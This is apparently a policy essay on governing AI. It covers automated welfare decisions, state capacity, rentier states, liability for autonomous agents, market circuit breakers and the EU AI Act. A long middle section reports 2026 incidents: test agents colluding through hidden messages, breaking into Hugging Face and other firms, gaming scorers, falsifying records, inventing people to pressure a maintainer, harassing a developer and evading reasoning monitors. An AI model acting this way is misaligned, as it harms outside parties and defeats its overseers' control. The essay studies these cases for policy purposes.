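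Decisions become harder to explain when a model writes its own account of them, since a claimant may spend her appeal answering a reason that did not lead to the refusal. The law could reduce this problem by making the agency defend each refusal with the evidence and rule in its letter, however the model reached its conclusion, and lose if the evidence did not support the refusal. Legislatures could also require an agency that keeps losing on the same point either to appeal to a higher court or to change its practice for everyone. Under that requirement, Australia's 29 tribunal decisions would have protected far more people than those who brought the cases.

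These remedies already exist in some form, so by the test used here the failures are amplified problems. But the remedies depend on officials and judges who can assess a claim themselves. When Michigan stopped letting MiDAS decide fraud cases alone, it gave the decisions to trained staff. An agency that had replaced those staff with AI would first have to recruit and train new ones while claimants waited for their money.

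## How AI changes what states can do and whom they depend on

The welfare scandals began when governments used software to demand money from far more people than their staff could have investigated by hand. AI could increase state capacity, which is a government's ability to carry out its decisions. A country with too little of it cannot collect taxes or keep order. But software that does officials' work also reduces the number of people a government needs, and governments have often granted people rights because they needed those people's work, taxes or military service.

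### Catching firms that do not exist

Software can help find one kind of value-added tax (VAT) fraud. A firm charges VAT on its sales and subtracts the VAT it has paid to suppliers. Bogus firms, which exist only on paper, exploit this by reporting false transactions with genuine firms, as Mahajan, Mittal and Reich explain in *Catching Value Added Tax evaders in Delhi using Machine Learning* (2019). If a shop owes 100 rupees of VAT on its sales but has a false invoice showing that it paid a supplier 80 rupees of VAT, it hands over only 20, and nobody pays the other 80. Press reports put Delhi's losses at about $300 million a year, and the city has few inspectors to look for the culprits.

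Barwahwala, Mahajan and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Accuracy Enough?*, tested a remedy in an Indian state. They trained a model on several years of tax returns to identify nonexistent firms, and inspectors visited firms that it flagged. To measure the visits' effect, the researchers kept a randomly chosen group of firms off the inspectors' list. The visits confirmed that the model was accurate, but they did not lead the tax department to cancel significantly more fraudulent registrations or recover significantly more tax.

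The researchers blame selection bias and friction inside the department. Selection bias can arise when a model learns from firms that officials have already caught, because it may then mostly find firms they would have caught anyway. The friction included a missing follow-up process, Bullock and colleagues report, which better predictions could not supply. A general AI system might supply part of that process, since it could also write the notices, prepare the cancellations and chase late replies, but a senior official would still have to authorize it to do so.

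Results also depend on whom a tax office pursues. *Ghosting the Tax Authority* (Carrillo, Donaldson and colleagues, 2022) reports that Ecuador's government recovered substantial sums by pursuing the clients of fake firms instead of the firms themselves. Fake firms have little to seize, whereas their clients are real businesses with bank accounts. In Senegal, *How To Target Enforcement* (2021) compared audits chosen by a simple risk score, which used no machine learning, with audits chosen by inspectors. The score brought no clear improvement, and the inspectors' audits recovered more money because the inspectors had picked larger firms.

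More advanced methods may do better. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues calculate from Italian records that replacing the least promising tenth of sole-trader audits with ones chosen by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by as much as 38%. However, the Indian trial is a reason not to assume that the detected money would be collected.

### Facial recognition in China

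Police may have less trouble putting AI to use. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied Chinese local governments' purchases of facial recognition between 2013 and 2019, before general-purpose models were in wide use. They combined news reports of 9,267 protests, public demands and threats with records of almost three million government contracts, including about 28,000 that police and other security bodies signed with facial-recognition companies. After unrest broke out, local security agencies bought more of the technology, mostly within three months.

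It was harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police bought the software where they expected trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make it look as if facial recognition caused protests. Beraja and colleagues avoided this problem by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but which police don't control. They estimated how much unrest the local weather would normally bring when people were protesting elsewhere in China, then checked whether less of that unrest occurred where police already owned more facial recognition.

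An increase of one standard deviation (a measure of how much places typically differ) in police AI cut the weather's effect on unrest by about a quarter. A similar increase in police AI combined with high-resolution cameras cut it by at least half, though cameras alone made no clear difference. AI bought by bodies such as hospitals and schools did not have this effect, so the tendency of well-run places to buy more technology probably does not explain the result. The simplest version of the main result passes only a lenient test of statistical significance, but the result is stronger after adjusting for population. Beraja and colleagues do not claim that China owes its political stability mainly to AI.

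The purchases also helped the industry. Within two years of winning a first security contract in an area with recent unrest, a company had produced about 49% more software, including products for private customers, and it became three times as likely to start exporting.

By the test used here, this is an amplified problem. Police photographed demonstrators and paid informers long before they had facial recognition, and the familiar remedies are warrants, limits on what police may keep, and courts that can punish abuse. Facial recognition has not made these protections useless. China's citizens lack them because the Communist Party controls the courts. But a year after buying the technology, police departments were hiring significantly fewer officers, and more of those they did hire worked at desks, which suggests a different kind of change.

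### The narrow corridor

Too little state capacity can also endanger freedom. Bullock and colleagues borrow a theory from Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson, who argue that liberty survives only in a "narrow corridor" between a state too weak to keep order or protect anyone's rights and one strong enough to suppress society. A country stays in the corridor only while its government and its organised citizens keep each other in check. Bullock and colleagues think AGI could push a country out in either direction, depending on whether the state or everyone else makes better use of AGI.

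The political scientist James C. Scott argued that states can regulate only what they can measure, which is why they keep registers of births and require companies to file accounts. Electronic payments made trade easier to tax and helped shrink India's black market, while cryptocurrencies gave criminals a new way to launder money. General AI could further help governments monitor activity and help people hide it. A government could analyse every camera feed as it arrived, and a tax evader could use AI to design a chain of companies too complicated for an inspector to follow.

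Bullock and colleagues describe three ways AI affects government. One is through officials' discretion, their freedom to judge individual cases. Today's automation often works best on simple cases, sometimes with unfair results. The US tax service audits many people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low-paid workers, partly because its automated system can handle their simple returns. These audits fall disproportionately on Black single mothers. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich.

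The danger is perfect enforcement, because legislators write many rules expecting officials to overlook trivial breaches. Drivers often roll through a stop sign at an empty junction, and police rarely bother them. When Tesla's driving software did the same, the US road safety regulator had the company recall it in 2022. A government that enforced every rule this way on people would be oppressive even if each rule were reasonable. But legislatures can rewrite rules that are too strict. As long as voters can still make them do so, perfect enforcement is an amplified problem of narrow AI rather than a new one.

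AI can also change how government agencies are structured. Researchers distinguish street-level agencies, where officials meet the public and decide cases, from system-level agencies, where software applies the rules and officials rarely decide individual cases. Narrow AI suits system-level agencies only when the decisions are simple, but general AI could extend this structure to work that needs judgment. A department might then consist of one system that runs as many copies of itself as the work requires, or of AI agents that fill the posts in an ordinary hierarchy.

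Bullock and colleagues worry most about centralisation in this channel, since a few people who controlled the system would control the agency. A hierarchy of AI agents could keep separate offices for deciding, checking and paying, but those offices would not check one another as human officials can if all the agents were copies of one model and took orders from the same minister.

The remaining channel is democratic feedback. Bullock and colleagues discuss "digital twins", AI models of individual citizens that could vote on their behalf when they lacked the time or knowledge. They suppose that a twin might represent its owner's interests correctly in 99% of cases. Whether that is good enough depends on whether the errors favour one side. In a referendum where ten million twins vote and 5.1 million of their owners favour the proposal, random errors would make about 51,000 supporters' twins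 vote no and 49,000 opponents' twins vote yes, so the result would hardly change. If every error favoured the "no" side, 100,000 yes votes would become no votes and the referendum would be tied. Errors in one direction are more likely if all the twins run on the same model.

Election officials could detect this by asking a random sample of people how they would have voted, if people still formed their own opinions. Bullock and colleagues also worry about dignity, because citizens who leave politics to a proxy may give up their part in governing together.

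Samuel Hammond, one of the three, had earlier described the weak-state side of the corridor in *AI and Leviathan* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023). In his scenario, the US government barely adapts. By the early 2030s, AI-written lawsuits overwhelm the courts, AI accountants make tax returns too complicated to audit, and people turn to private arbitrators. Later, neighbourhoods buy their own drones, and cities reorganise as companies with checkpoints. Hammond cites ride-hailing as a precedent. In about five years, taxis' share of trips in New York fell from roughly 90% to 10%, and private platforms took over much of the work of keeping drivers honest.

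The ride-hailing precedent supports a milder conclusion than the scenario does. New York later capped the number of ride-hailing vehicles and set minimum pay for their drivers, regaining by ordinary means much of the control it had lost. A court that receives too many lawsuits can charge higher fees, dismiss groundless claims faster or use AI itself. Governments that are slow to respond face an amplified version of a familiar problem, since some countries already lack a working state for reasons other than AI.

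### What rulers need from citizens

The corridor stays open partly because the state depends on its citizens. Bullock and colleagues cite research suggesting that factory work favoured democracy because it made mass protest more likely and more costly to suppress. Carvalho (2025) similarly argues in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that industrial countries built unemployment insurance, pensions and public education to prevent socialist revolution.

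Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from much the same dependence as Kulveit and colleagues and use it to predict how public spending would change. They argue that governments look after people who bring in money or who can threaten their hold on power. Good schools, roads and courts pay for themselves when a government taxes wages, and that return would disappear if AI did the work. Parents might still want a human teacher for their children, but the state would have less reason to pay for one.

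Drago and Laine's argument goes beyond the erosion of the tax base, since a government could have plenty of revenue and still no longer need its citizens. They suggest tracking the sources of government revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies supplied 11.5% of government revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich states. Oil supplies about 75% of Saudi Arabia's government revenue. Drago and Laine would take a shift towards the Saudi pattern, with AI companies in place of oil, as a sign that the "intelligence curse" had begun.

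Rich democracies spend heavily on retired people, who do little paid work and will not serve in the army, largely because they vote. This is a difficulty for the argument, and it means Drago and Laine's prediction requires AI to weaken elections as well as wages. One way this could happen, they suggest, is that a country that taxed AI companies to pay everyone an income might fall behind countries that did not. Pensioners also have allies that a population without work would lack, since most voters who pay for pensions expect to receive one themselves.

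Carvalho describes the extreme case, which he calls a tail risk, an unlikely but disastrous outcome. In this scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules because they want growth and fear foreign rivals. The companies use this advantage to buy up industries such as energy and logistics, and then merge with the security services. Together they can punish a country by cutting off software it cannot do without. Once AI and robots do the work, the elite has no reason to support public education or a basic income. Ordinary people see little point in learning skills and fall further behind the machines. Carvalho cites the devastation of indigenous societies under colonialism as a precedent.

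The early steps depend on the leading companies staying ahead, as Carvalho accepts, though Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that any lead will last. Carvalho considers competition policy a critical tool, and it is a good remedy for monopolies, which governments have broken up before. But he also says that the later steps do not depend on a monopoly, because a hundred competing AI companies would not need workers any more than a single company would.

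### What oil states can show

Drago and Laine base their forecast on rentier states, which get their income from a natural resource instead of from taxing their people. According to the "resource curse" theory in economics, such countries often grow more slowly and leave more of their people poor. Scholars disagree about whether oil also keeps dictators in power.

In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic. He proposed that oil money lets governments tax lightly, buy support and fund repression, and that it brings wealth without the education and specialised jobs that help people to organise. In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo objected that such comparisons may mistake older differences between countries for the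 effects of oil. A country with weak institutions, for example, might end up with both a dictator and an economy that produces little except oil. Haber and Menaldo followed individual countries over much longer periods and found that growing reliance on resources did not make them more authoritarian, and many of their estimates linked it to more democracy.

Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in 2014 that averaging over such a long period hides a change in the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil. Governments then nationalised their oil industries, and Andersen and Ross found that afterwards oil wealth did make dictatorships less likely to become democracies.

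If the danger comes from income that rulers control, a valuable industry does not create it until the state captures the industry's profits. Economists propose public investment funds and taxes on AI capital, which would keep the state solvent when taxes on wages no longer could. But these would also give the state the kind of revenue that frees a government from its voters. A fund that paid its returns directly to citizens would reduce this risk, since a ruler would have to take the money from them openly before spending it.

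Existing institutions also matter. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remains one, although oil provides about 30% of state revenue. Most countries that lead in AI, apart from China, also held free elections before the technology arrived. But Norway's example is only partly reassuring, because its government still needs Norwegians to work, pay taxes and staff the police.

Oman and Equatorial Guinea, both dictatorships, are a useful comparison for AI. Drago and Laine quote Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared the two. Each country earned slightly more than $8,000 a person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and each had kept the same ruler since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, and the state hardly existed outside the security services.

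Eibl and Hertog attribute the difference to the threats rulers faced. Oman's sultan did not need his subjects' taxes, but he spent the first half of the 1970s fighting a Marxist rebellion and used public services to win people over. This supports only half of Drago and Laine's argument, because it shows that people who bring in no revenue can still get schools and clinics if they are dangerous to neglect. It also makes the Chinese evidence more troubling, because if fear of revolt led Oman to build clinics, then technology that prevents revolts weakens the reason to build them, even if AI never becomes general.

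AI also differs from oil in other ways. Oil eventually runs out, so rulers have a reason to develop the rest of the economy, whereas AI keeps improving. But AI models can be copied, unlike oil fields, so competition could drive down the price of AI until nobody earned much from owning a model, though the owners of data centres and power stations might still do well. The greatest difference is that rulers of oil states can do without taxpayers but still need officials and soldiers. Their history therefore provides no evidence about how rulers would behave if AI could replace those people too.

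### Orders that somebody has to obey

East Germany shows why a state's dependence on its police and soldiers matters. Its secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 employees in 1989 and an even larger network of informers, so the government knew a great deal about its opponents. On 9 October that year, some 70,000 people marched through Leipzig. Armed police and soldiers were waiting, but they let the march pass, and the country's leader resigned nine days later. AI could have given the Stasi better information with fewer staff, but it would not have changed the outcome in Leipzig unless it could also have replaced the armed police and soldiers.

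Neither facial recognition nor today's general-purpose models can do that. AI may automate office work first, as Drago and Laine expect, with robots capable of physical work arriving later. Until those robots arrive, a ruler would need fewer clerks and taxpayers but as many soldiers as before, and would have good reason to pay the soldiers well and neglect everyone else. Equatorial Guinea already looks much like this. Such a government would be an amplified version of a military regime, and its soldiers could still change sides.

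An obedient army of machines would create a new governance problem. If a president ignores a court ruling today, the judges depend on officials, police and soldiers to take their side. Elections depend on the same people to remove a defeated leader who won't leave. If AI systems carried out every order and all of them answered to the president, a clearer constitution or more judges would not help.

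A legislature could require military and police AI to refuse unlawful orders, or require approval from a second authority, such as a court, before the systems could act inside the country. Either rule would work only if the software reliably followed it, and the president's own contractors might have written that software. Weapons inspectors, who today mostly check whether a system works, would also have to establish whose orders it follows.

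## Whether AI systems that act on their own are a new thing to govern

A machine army is dangerous because it does whatever its commander orders, but AI agents can also do harm that nobody ordered. In the summer of 2026, agents under test at OpenAI, Anthropic and a British government institute attacked organisations that had nothing to do with the tests, and in one case tried to deceive people. Mueller had written in 2025 that such behaviour had appeared only in experiments. One reading of these incidents is that the testers failed to secure and supervise their tests, and that autonomy just gives careless people a new way to cause harm. Another is that the systems discounted evidence of harm and cooperated in ways nobody intended, so careful people could have the same trouble. The difference matters in court because judges usually ask who should have prevented the harm.

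### Tools, products, employees and companies

Existing liability rules each cover part of what an AI agent does. A gardener who carelessly injures a neighbour with a chainsaw has to pay for the injury. If the chain broke because of a defect, the manufacturer usually pays, and in many countries it has to pay even if it took every reasonable precaution. If the gardener works for a landscaping firm, the firm pays for his carelessness on the job, however well it trained him. The firm is a legal person, so the neighbour can sue it and collect from its assets.

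| Legal category | Who answers for harm | Where an AI agent fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Tool | The user, if careless | The user may give a lawful instruction and never see the steps that follow |
| Product | The manufacturer, if the product was defective | The agent may be a research model that nobody has sold |
| Employee | The employer, for wrongs committed in the course of the job | The employee must have broken a legal duty, and software has none |
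| Company | The company, from its own assets | An agent owns nothing, so winning a case against it would be worthless |

Despite these gaps, a victim can usually sue someone. After the chatbot on Air Canada's website misinformed a bereaved customer about refunds, the airline argued in 2024, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and made the airline pay. A European Union directive that member states must apply from 9 December 2026 confirms that software counts as a product.

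Criminal law has a wider gap. An engineer who broke into another company's servers could go to prison. But hacking offences in the United States and Britain require intent, so if an AI agent did the same against its developer's wishes, nobody would have committed the offence. Legislatures have closed similar gaps before. Since 2011, British law has punished companies that fail to prevent bribery by people acting for them, unless they had adequate safeguards. A parliament could write the same rule for hacking by AI agents.

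### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking exercises. Each agent was supposed to work without internet access and by itself, or at least apart from agents doing other exercises. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 of them found a way to leave one another messages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in five days, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face.

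Many of the agents were given impossible tasks. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that these made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed. The agents soon worked out how to produce correct answers without doing the tasks, but they expected an automatic scorer to reject such answers. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

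The agents ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained a limited amount of private data. Some later took control of a group of OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI did not learn of the breach at Hugging Face until a week after it happened, according to Fortune (2026). By then the attack was over. Many of the agents had stopped at the same moment on 12 July, for reasons METR could not establish, and Hugging Face had shut out the rest the next day.

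OpenAI's own account contains much of the evidence for human fault. The company had not applied the safeguards it uses for customers. When it later tested the model with ChatGPT's usual instructions and controls, the tendency to break into other systems could fall more than 100-fold. OpenAI was also not running its program for monitoring the models' written reasoning on these tests, and it says the program's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. One team had noticed agents exchanging messages in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July did not know this, and the tests resumed. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told Scientific American that a lack of monitoring was the common failure in that summer's incidents.

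The way the agents cooperated supports the other reading. OpenAI trains some agents to share work on a single task, and it believes the habit spread from that training. Nobody told agents with different tasks to find one another, assign jobs, or persuade others to risk failing their own exercises for the group's benefit. METR found that agents recognised the attack as outside their assignments, yet more than 90% of those already active on the message board joined in. One agent held back because it had no permission to attack Hugging Face, but when another posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, the first treated this as authorisation. A few agents refused to take part, and some tried to stop the transfer of private data.

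The incident partly supports Mueller's view. OpenAI illustrates cheating with the same boat-racing game he uses, and it found that training had rewarded some of the agents' behaviour. But Hugging Face was not part of the experiment, so people outside the laboratory can no longer take reassurance from his claim that such things happen only in experiments. His remedy of rewriting a bad target is also too narrow, because the agents were trying to defeat a scoring rule that did not exist. OpenAI is now training models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust instructions from unauthorised agents. It also paused some training and made monitoring compulsory for its more capable models.

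METR's three investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had about 1,300 records of agents' work, often many millions of tokens long. If each were only a million tokens, or about 750,000 words, one person reading 250 words a minute would need more than 30 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had supplied about 5% of the agents in the attack. They caught it making mistakes and adopting the viewpoint of the agent whose record it was reading, and they could not rule out that it had misled them. At least 96 of the records contained entries that agents had falsified, though the ones METR found were all small, obvious tests meant to fool the scorer.

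Accident investigators have always depended on records and instruments such as flight recorders, but an AI system used to check agents' records might be biased in the agents' favour. For now this is an amplified problem, since a hundred people could read the records in about four months. It would become a new problem if agents produced evidence faster than any affordable number of people could check it and no AI system could be trusted to help.

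### Anthropic changes its mind

Nine days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three similar cases. In August, Anthropic found a fourth in records that its first scan had missed. In each case, an outside company had built a hacking exercise and the instructions said the model had no internet access, but a setup mistake had left it connected.

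The models did real damage. In its September assessment, Anthropic describes how Claude Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional target of the same name, downloaded its users' data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed, and used a password from one of them to enter a security company's database. An unreleased research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped once it concluded that they were real. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 attacked outside systems after failing to abandon its task.

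In July Anthropic said the incidents were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. By September it thought it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote. Its researchers restarted Mythos 5 from points in the original record and gave it clearer evidence that its surroundings were real. The model became more likely to mention possible harm, but its behaviour hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies that saw the same evidence without the earlier reasoning were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that let it continue, and had recklessly pursued its task.

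Courts judging whether a person was reckless have to infer what she knew from what she said and did. Investigators can run an AI model again in almost exactly the same situation with one fact changed, which no court can do with a person. Recklessness may therefore be easier to judge in an AI system than in a human defendant, provided the developer keeps the model and lets outsiders run it.

Human error still explains how the models reached real targets. Anthropic believes none of this would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet. The instructions also did not say which systems were off limits. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when researchers added signs that it lacked permission. Anthropic found no coordination between agents, no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned task, so it does not consider this a new kind of misalignment.

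That description fits Mueller's account of machines without motives of their own, though the deleted records count against his claim about experiments. It also fits the definition of an amplified problem, with one exception. When Anthropic ran some of its newer monitoring programs on the Mythos 5 record, they missed the attack because the model's reasoning led them to treat the surroundings as simulated, though other monitors caught it. Supervisors have long accepted subordinates' excuses, but this failure suggests that a company should not rely solely on software that reads an agent's explanations.

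### A British test reaches real people

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, connected its agents to the internet on purpose. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 attempts at hacking exercises, using seven models. In ten attempts, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations outside the exercise. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

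In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project and invented several people to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI ended all the runs within an hour of its first security alert and has found no resulting harm, but it says several cases came close to causing harm.

AISI had disabled the models' security filters, had no monitoring designed for the test, and had not told the agents to leave real people alone. Some instructions wrongly implied that the exercise had no permitted solution. The programmer Willison (2026) wrote that AISI had "accidentally attacked other companies while running an evaluation", which puts the responsibility on the people who ran it. However, some agents went outside the exercise even when they had everything they needed to solve it properly. Nobody had asked for deception. Later agents also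 found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind.

AISI's follow-up in October suggested that the misconfigured test explained less of Mythos 5's behaviour than it had seemed to. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recreated the situation in simulations. Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for treating its targets as simulated, and it often attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but weaker results.

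Newer Anthropic models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the cause was improved training or the models' awareness that they were being tested. If it was awareness, good test results would be weak evidence of how the models behave outside tests. The benefit office would face the same failure of sampling. Newer models are also not always safer. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra made such attacks more often than two of its predecessors.

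AISI says that deception of this kind was largely theoretical until recently, so Mueller's claim about experiments was reasonable when he made it. An incident involving an agent called MJ Rathbun is stronger evidence against the claim because it happened outside a test. According to Anthropic (2026), a volunteer who maintains matplotlib, a charting library, rejected code the agent had submitted. The agent then published a personal attack on him to make him reverse the decision. Defamation and harassment are old wrongs, and the obvious person to hold responsible is whoever started the agent, if the victim can find out who that was.

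### Agents in groups

The agents that attacked Hugging Face achieved more together than they could have separately. METR estimates that one agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Of 30 agents that the investigators picked at random, nine had at some point received work traceable to that agent. About a fifth of the agents on the board were taking part in the attack before one showed that it could read Hugging Face's files. Most of the others then quickly joined.

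This was a single event, and METR could not run the main model, so we cannot tell from the records how many agents would have attacked without encouragement. But the records point to a weakness in rules that treat each AI system as a separate product. An inspector who tested one agent at a time might see nothing worse than an attempt to cheat on an exercise, and approve the agent. An office could then run hundreds of identical copies of that agent together and get a coordinated break-in.

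Groups of people also do things that their members would not do alone, and the law often responds by holding a company responsible for what its staff do together. That would work for agents with a single operator. OpenAI ran all the agents that attacked Hugging Face, so no court would have to divide the blame among 700 agents. Inspectors could also test agents in groups. Responsibility would be harder to assign if several companies' agents had taken part, because each company could claim that the others' agents started the attack.

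### Whether negligence law could reach OpenAI

The Record reported that the summer's incidents raised questions about liability. A victim who sued OpenAI over an attack like the one on Hugging Face would probably claim ordinary negligence, arguing that a reasonable person would have anticipated the harm and taken precautions. If such a claim could succeed, liability law could deal with at least some autonomous agents without special rules.

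OpenAI's report would probably help the victim. In it, the company admits that some early signs "should have triggered an earlier response". It also found that existing monitors would have raised the alarm, which suggests that precautions were available. OpenAI could answer that the agents combined software flaws that nobody knew about, but courts usually require a defendant to have foreseen only the general kind of harm, not every detail.

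Autonomy may make OpenAI's defence harder. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by showing that another person's deliberate act, such as a thief's use of a stolen car, came between its carelessness and the harm. An AI agent is not a person in law, so its attack would probably not count as such an act. And if OpenAI won because nobody could have foreseen the attack, the next company whose agents did something similar would struggle to argue the same.

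Liability has other limits. Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, but OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July. If an operator kept quiet, a victim of its agents might never learn whom to sue, as often happens to victims of human hackers. Lawsuits that rely on voluntary reports could also make companies less willing to publish them. METR says that while writing its report, it worried about discouraging developers from inviting investigators. According to The Decoder, METR wants companies to log such incidents and submit the worst to independent study.

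US aviation law is a partial model. It keeps the conclusions of official crash investigators out of lawsuits for damages, so investigators can concentrate on causes while victims prove their case from other evidence. AI developers have no such arrangement, but a legislature could create one without deciding whether AI agents are a new thing to govern.

### What circuit breakers needed

Regulators have already dealt with harm from automated systems that no single firm controlled. On 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and mostly recovered within about half an hour. The two federal market regulators described a feedback loop in their report that September. One fund company's program was selling about $4.1 billion of futures contracts at a speed based on trading volume, regardless of price. High-speed programs at other firms bought the contracts and resold them to one another, which raised the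 volume and made the first program sell faster. An automatic five-second pause on the futures exchange interrupted the loop, and prices steadied.

The programs had followed their instructions, and a check on each one separately might have found nothing wrong. Stock markets had been able to halt all trading since shortly after the crash of 1987, but the fall in May 2010 was not deep enough to trigger a halt. The hazard was partly new, but regulators could extend this existing remedy within weeks. In June they approved circuit breakers for individual shares, which stopped trading in a share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. In November they required brokers to check customers' automated orders before passing them to an exchange.

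This remedy was quick because every trade goes through an exchange, problems are visible in the price, and exchanges can cancel absurd trades afterwards. AI agents lack these advantages. They can act through millions of websites, there is no single measure of their danger, and nobody can undo the theft of private data.

A developer can still build a circuit breaker for its own computers. Under rules that OpenAI described in August, staff called in for the most severe alerts must pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In Congress, Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, have sponsored an AI Kill Switch Act, and Forkast reports that Lieu called it more urgent after AISI's disclosure. The broker rule may be easier to copy, because it places the duty on whoever connects an automated system to the outside world. A similar rule would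 have covered OpenAI, Anthropic's contractor and AISI, but it would do little against an operator who was anonymous or beyond the regulator's reach.

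## Whether rules for particular uses can cover general systems

The rule for brokers was fairly easy to write because brokers do one kind of business. Much of the law that applies to AI has the same advantage, because it governs a particular use, such as diagnosing patients or lending money, and applies to anyone who does it, whatever tools they choose. A general-purpose model has no particular use when its developer finishes training it. Legislators must therefore either wait until somebody puts it to a use or place duties on the developer beforehand. The laws of 2021 to 2026 are good evidence of how much legislators could cover by waiting.

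### Rules that start from a use

The FDA treats software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat disease. It can then ask for evidence on a specific question, such as how many tumours the program misses. A chatbot offered for general purposes usually needs no approval, even if people use it to check photographs of their moles. Lending and benefits laws instead regulate the decision. An American lender that refuses a loan must tell the applicant the main reasons, so a lender that can't explain its model's refusals breaks the law however accurate the model is. Australian tribunals could reject Robodebt's debts without examining its software because they were reviewing the decision that a person owed money.

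Model-based regulation places duties on the developer before anyone knows what customers will do with the model, so the regulator has to ask broad questions, such as whether the model could help someone attack a power grid. It can't ask how many tumours the model misses, because the developer may never have meant the model to look for any.

Since 2007, European chemicals law has usually required a company to register a substance if it makes or imports a tonne or more of it in a year. The company must supply more safety data at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. Weight is a crude guide to danger, but inspectors can check it before anyone is hurt. Rules for AI models use computing power in much the same way.

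### How Europe's law gained a second layer

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The proposal sorted AI systems into four classes, mostly by use. It would ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments. "High-risk" uses included ranking job applicants, scoring borrowers and deciding benefit claims. Anyone selling a system for a high-risk use would have to manage its risks, check its training data, keep records and make human supervision possible. Companies offering chatbots would only have to make sure users knew they were talking to a machine. Most other software, such as spam filters, would face no new requirements.

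This scheme relied on each system having an intended purpose, the feature that Doker criticises. The developer of a general-purpose model could truthfully say that it intended no high-risk purpose. An employer who used the model to rank applicants would then have most of the duties, but no access to the training data and no way to change the model. Classifying every general-purpose model as high-risk would have made a company that used one to write advertisements pay for safeguards designed for hiring. As late as November 2023, France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct for models instead of binding rules. The compromise of December 2023 kept the classes and added a separate layer of rules for models.

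Every developer of a general-purpose model now has to document it, publish a summary of its training data, and tell the businesses that build on it what it can and cannot do. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes systemic risk once training has taken more than 10^25 operations. Developers can estimate the number with a rule of thumb:

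training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the pieces of text it trains on. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^24 operations, just under the threshold of 10^25. Training it on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10^25 operations and cross the threshold. The developer of a model above the threshold can argue that the model is not dangerous, and the Commission can add a model below it because of the model's abilities or number of users.

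The two layers complement each other in the example of the imaginary benefit office. If the office sets up a general-purpose assistant to assess claims, the law treats it as the provider of a high-risk system, as though it had built the system itself. The office has to test the assistant on its own claims, which the developer has never seen, and the developer has to give the office the technical information it could not work out alone.

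### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law that officials call the Digital Omnibus. It postponed the duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those for hiring, credit and law enforcement, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. Products such as medical devices have until August 2028. The Commission had proposed a delay largely because the technical standards for showing compliance were late.

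The duties in the model layer began on schedule in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine developers since August 2026. The use-based rules, which looked like the most familiar part of the Act in 2021, do not apply yet. Until they do, a claimant whom an AI system has wrongly refused has to rely on older laws about data protection, discrimination and official decisions. Because nobody has yet enforced the use-based rules, their delay is not evidence that such rules fail for general-purpose AI.

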